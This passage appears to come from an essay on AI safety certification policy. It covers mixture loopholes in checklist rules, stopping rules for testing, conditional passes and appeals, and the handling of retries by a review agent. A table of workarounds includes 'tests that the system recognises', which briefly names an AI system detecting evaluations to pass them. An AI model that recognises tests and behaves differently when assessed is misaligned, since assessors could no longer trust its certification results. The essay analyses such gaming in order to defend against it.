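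The paper's main theorem is that a perfect menu exists only if any random mixture of two unacceptable systems is also unacceptable. The set of unacceptable systems must also include its boundary. A single limit on the failure rate meets the mixture condition. For example, choosing with equal odds between a system that fails 6% of the time and one that fails 8% of the time gives a 7% failure rate, which is still above any limit that both systems exceed. A checklist of separate limits often doesn't meet the condition. Suppose the rules require the rates of leaked addresses and wrongly rejected reviews to each be below 5%. Agent A leaks 8% of the time and never rejects wrongly, while agent B never leaks and wrongly rejects 8% of the time. A developer who randomly assigns half the reviews to each agent gets 4% on both measures and meets the rules without improving either agent.

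If A's and B's expected incomes from a piece of evidence are no more than the fee under any licence, neither is the mixture's, because it is the average of theirs. But an honestly built agent with 4% on both counts produces the same evidence as the mixture, so the menu excludes it too.

The theorem is less damaging to checklists than it sounds, because it treats the evidence as a single draw. An assessor with 400 independent cases can easily tell an agent with rates of 4% and 4% from A or B. The mixture's users also see fewer leaks than A's would. The mixture is a loophole mainly when the rule is meant to forbid the faulty parts themselves, or to protect a group that one of them treats badly. The paper suggests regulating a weighted average instead of using a checklist, or banning every mixture and accepting the loss of some good systems.

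Researchers tested the licences on two image classifiers that identify birds. One relied on the background, because 95% of the waterbirds in its training pictures appeared over water. The other was trained with a method that reduces this reliance. With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, the better classifier's licence grew to the cap, while the other never earned back its fee. The test used real classifiers but hypothetical companies and profits. The theory also assumes that providers know their own systems and respond rationally to expected profit, but a start-up desperate to launch may not respond that way.

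### Who decides when testing stops

Fees affect whether a developer starts or continues testing, but someone must still decide how much evidence is enough. In *Research and the Approval Process*, Henry and Ottaviani (2019) model a company that pays for research and benefits from approval whether or not its product is good. An evaluator wants to approve only good products. Both see all the results, and the company can give up at any time.

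As an illustration, suppose half of 1,000 systems are safe, and the assessor considers one unsafe system with a pass as bad as four safe ones are good. It would then break even on a system that is 80% likely to be safe. The points at which developers give up are invented, but the other results follow from them:

| Who decides | Chance of safety needed for a pass | Developer gives up at | Passes | Unsafe systems that pass | Safe systems without a pass |
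|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, with one application | 80% | 10% | 571 | 114 | 43 |
| The assessor, with a standard fixed in advance | 95% | 20% | 400 | 20 | 120 |
| The assessor, who can always ask for more | 98% | 30% | 294 | 6 | 212 |

A developer with one take-it-or-leave-it application stops testing as soon as the evidence is just good enough to pass. The assessor then gains nothing on balance, because the harm from the 114 unsafe systems that pass cancels out the benefit of the safe ones. An assessor that can always ask for more evidence demands too much, because it doesn't pay for the tests, and developers abandon many safe systems. Fixing the standard in advance is better for both sides than open-ended demands. In the example, developers get more passes and the assessor's net benefit rises from 265 to 300.

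Henry and Ottaviani also find that when research is expensive or delays are costly, the developer's control can be better for society because fewer good products are lost. Their measure of society's benefit includes the company's profit but not harm to bystanders. The case for a published standard is strong for AI systems with cheap automated tests, but weaker for expert tests that take weeks, because demanding too much could drive out developers of good systems.

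A regulator that considers the cost of research may also want to set the standard so high that hopeless applicants don't run tests at all. Henry and Ottaviani compare this to the FDA's power to stop human trials before they start. In 2013 the FDA put 8.9% of 1,410 applications on hold and eventually allowed about half of those to go ahead. An assessor could similarly refuse a resubmission with no credible repair before using any fresh test cases on it.

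A fresh test after a failure should be stricter, to make up for discarding the earlier failures. McClellan's work, by their account, seems to contradict this, because he finds that the best policy lowers the standard after bad news to keep the company from giving up too soon. But in his model the bad news still counts, so a company whose product now looks only 20% likely to be good needs a lot of favourable evidence even to reach the lower standard.

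Any advance commitment is hard to keep. *Dynamic Test Design* (2026), which models a candidate on probation, finds that some of the best policies require the tester to keep testing when it would rather hire or dismiss the candidate at once. An assessor who feels sure about a system will also be tempted to stop early, which is a good reason to publish the stopping rule before testing begins.

### Conditional passes, appeals and verified repairs

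Some assessments need more than two outcomes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes auditing whether staff at an AI company understand the code and experiments that AI tools helped them produce. Auditors pick a piece of work and question the people responsible at short notice, without letting them use AI to answer. The result is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A case can also be marked "unable to assess", awaiting appeal or closed after a verified repair.

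A conditional pass means the work has a gap in a less important area, which a named manager must fix by a deadline. The follow-up covers only that gap. A failure pauses the release of every system that depends on the work and makes an executive responsible for the repair. A unit that fails repeatedly can lose its authority to release anything. If the meeting doesn't happen in time, the work stays on hold until it does, so a team gains nothing by stalling. Safety certification could apply that last rule to developers who withdraw halfway through a test that is going badly.

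Conditional passes are riskier in a statistical test. If an assessor gave one to every system that missed the standard by a single failure and let it go on sale, the real limit would be 12 failures instead of 11, and the chance of passing for a system with a 5% failure rate would rise from 1.9% to 3.6%. Conditional passes suit faults unrelated to the failure rate, such as a missing contact for incident reports. A follow-up limited to the repaired fault would not detect that a new email filter had begun to block harmless reviews, so the assessor should add a sample of ordinary cases.

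Bodkin and colleagues want appeals to rely mainly on the original meeting, so that a team can't use the extra time to prepare. Restrictions stay in force until the appeal is over. In certification, an appeal would then mean grading the existing transcripts again. A new set of 400 cases would be a free second attempt and double a 5% system's chance of passing. The second grader should also check cases marked as successes, because the developer will dispute only the failures.

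Nobody has yet piloted comprehension audits, and Bodkin and colleagues call their own grading rules immature.

### The rules side by side

The figures here use the 400-trial test and the amounts from the earlier examples:

| Rule | What it changes | Cost to an honest developer after a false fail | Main way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of three attempts | Unsafe systems get fewer chances | One attempt fewer; a 3.3% system fails all three 30% of the time | A new name, subsidiary or assessor |
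| 90-day wait | Retrying becomes slow | 90 days' delay | Several versions entered at once |
| Fee for each attempt | Retrying becomes expensive | $250,000 | Tests that the system recognises |
| Explanation of changes | Empty changes become easier to spot | Nothing to explain | A plausible story |
| Registration before testing | Failures become visible | A false fail on file | Private rehearsals |
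| Stricter test after each failure | Unsafe systems pass less often | A 2% system's chance falls from 89% to 82% | A retry presented as a new product |
| Licence that grows with the evidence | A weak result earns little | A smaller licence | Income moved to another product |

Fees and stricter tests can partly replace each other. If a stricter second test halves the chance of a false pass, half the fee is enough to deter a developer who knows its system is unsafe.

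### An agent that returns after a week

Suppose the review agent has failed 12 of 400 trials when an open-ended test pauses. Its e-value is 2.9, well short of the 40 it needs. The developer adds a filter for spelled-out email addresses and applies again a week later.

The old agent failed narrowly, with 12 failures in 400 trials. If half of all applicants fail 2% of the time and the rest fail 5%, that result raises the chance that it is one of the better ones from 50% to 74%. Someone who knew only that it had failed deVadoss's fixed test would put the chance at 10%. A 90-day wait would therefore achieve little, since a week is long enough to add a filter and the next cases will be new.

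The assessor has to decide whether this is still the same agent. If the filter would have stopped several of the 12 failures, and practice cases confirm that it works, the agent counts as new. The developer registers it, pays $125,000 and starts again from an e-value of one. The e-value now has to reach 80, because the second attempt gets half the error allowance. If the true failure rate is 2%, that will take about 360 trials on average. If the filter is unrelated to the failures, the old test continues from 2.9 towards 40 with no new fee, and an agent with a 2% failure rate would need about 216 more trials.

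After such a narrow failure, the developer has no reason to pass off a trivial edit as a repair, because continuing the old test is cheaper and easier. At 14 failures, the old e-value falls below a half and starting again becomes easier. With 20 failures, a 2% agent would need about 840 more trials to finish the old test. The assessor should therefore scrutinize developers' explanations most closely when their systems have failed badly.

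If the filtered agent also fails, the assessor should look at its results on the practice cases. If those were poor too, the developer probably applied too early, and a waiting period before the third attempt would be reasonable. If the agent did well on the practice cases and narrowly missed again, more trials would be more useful than a delay.
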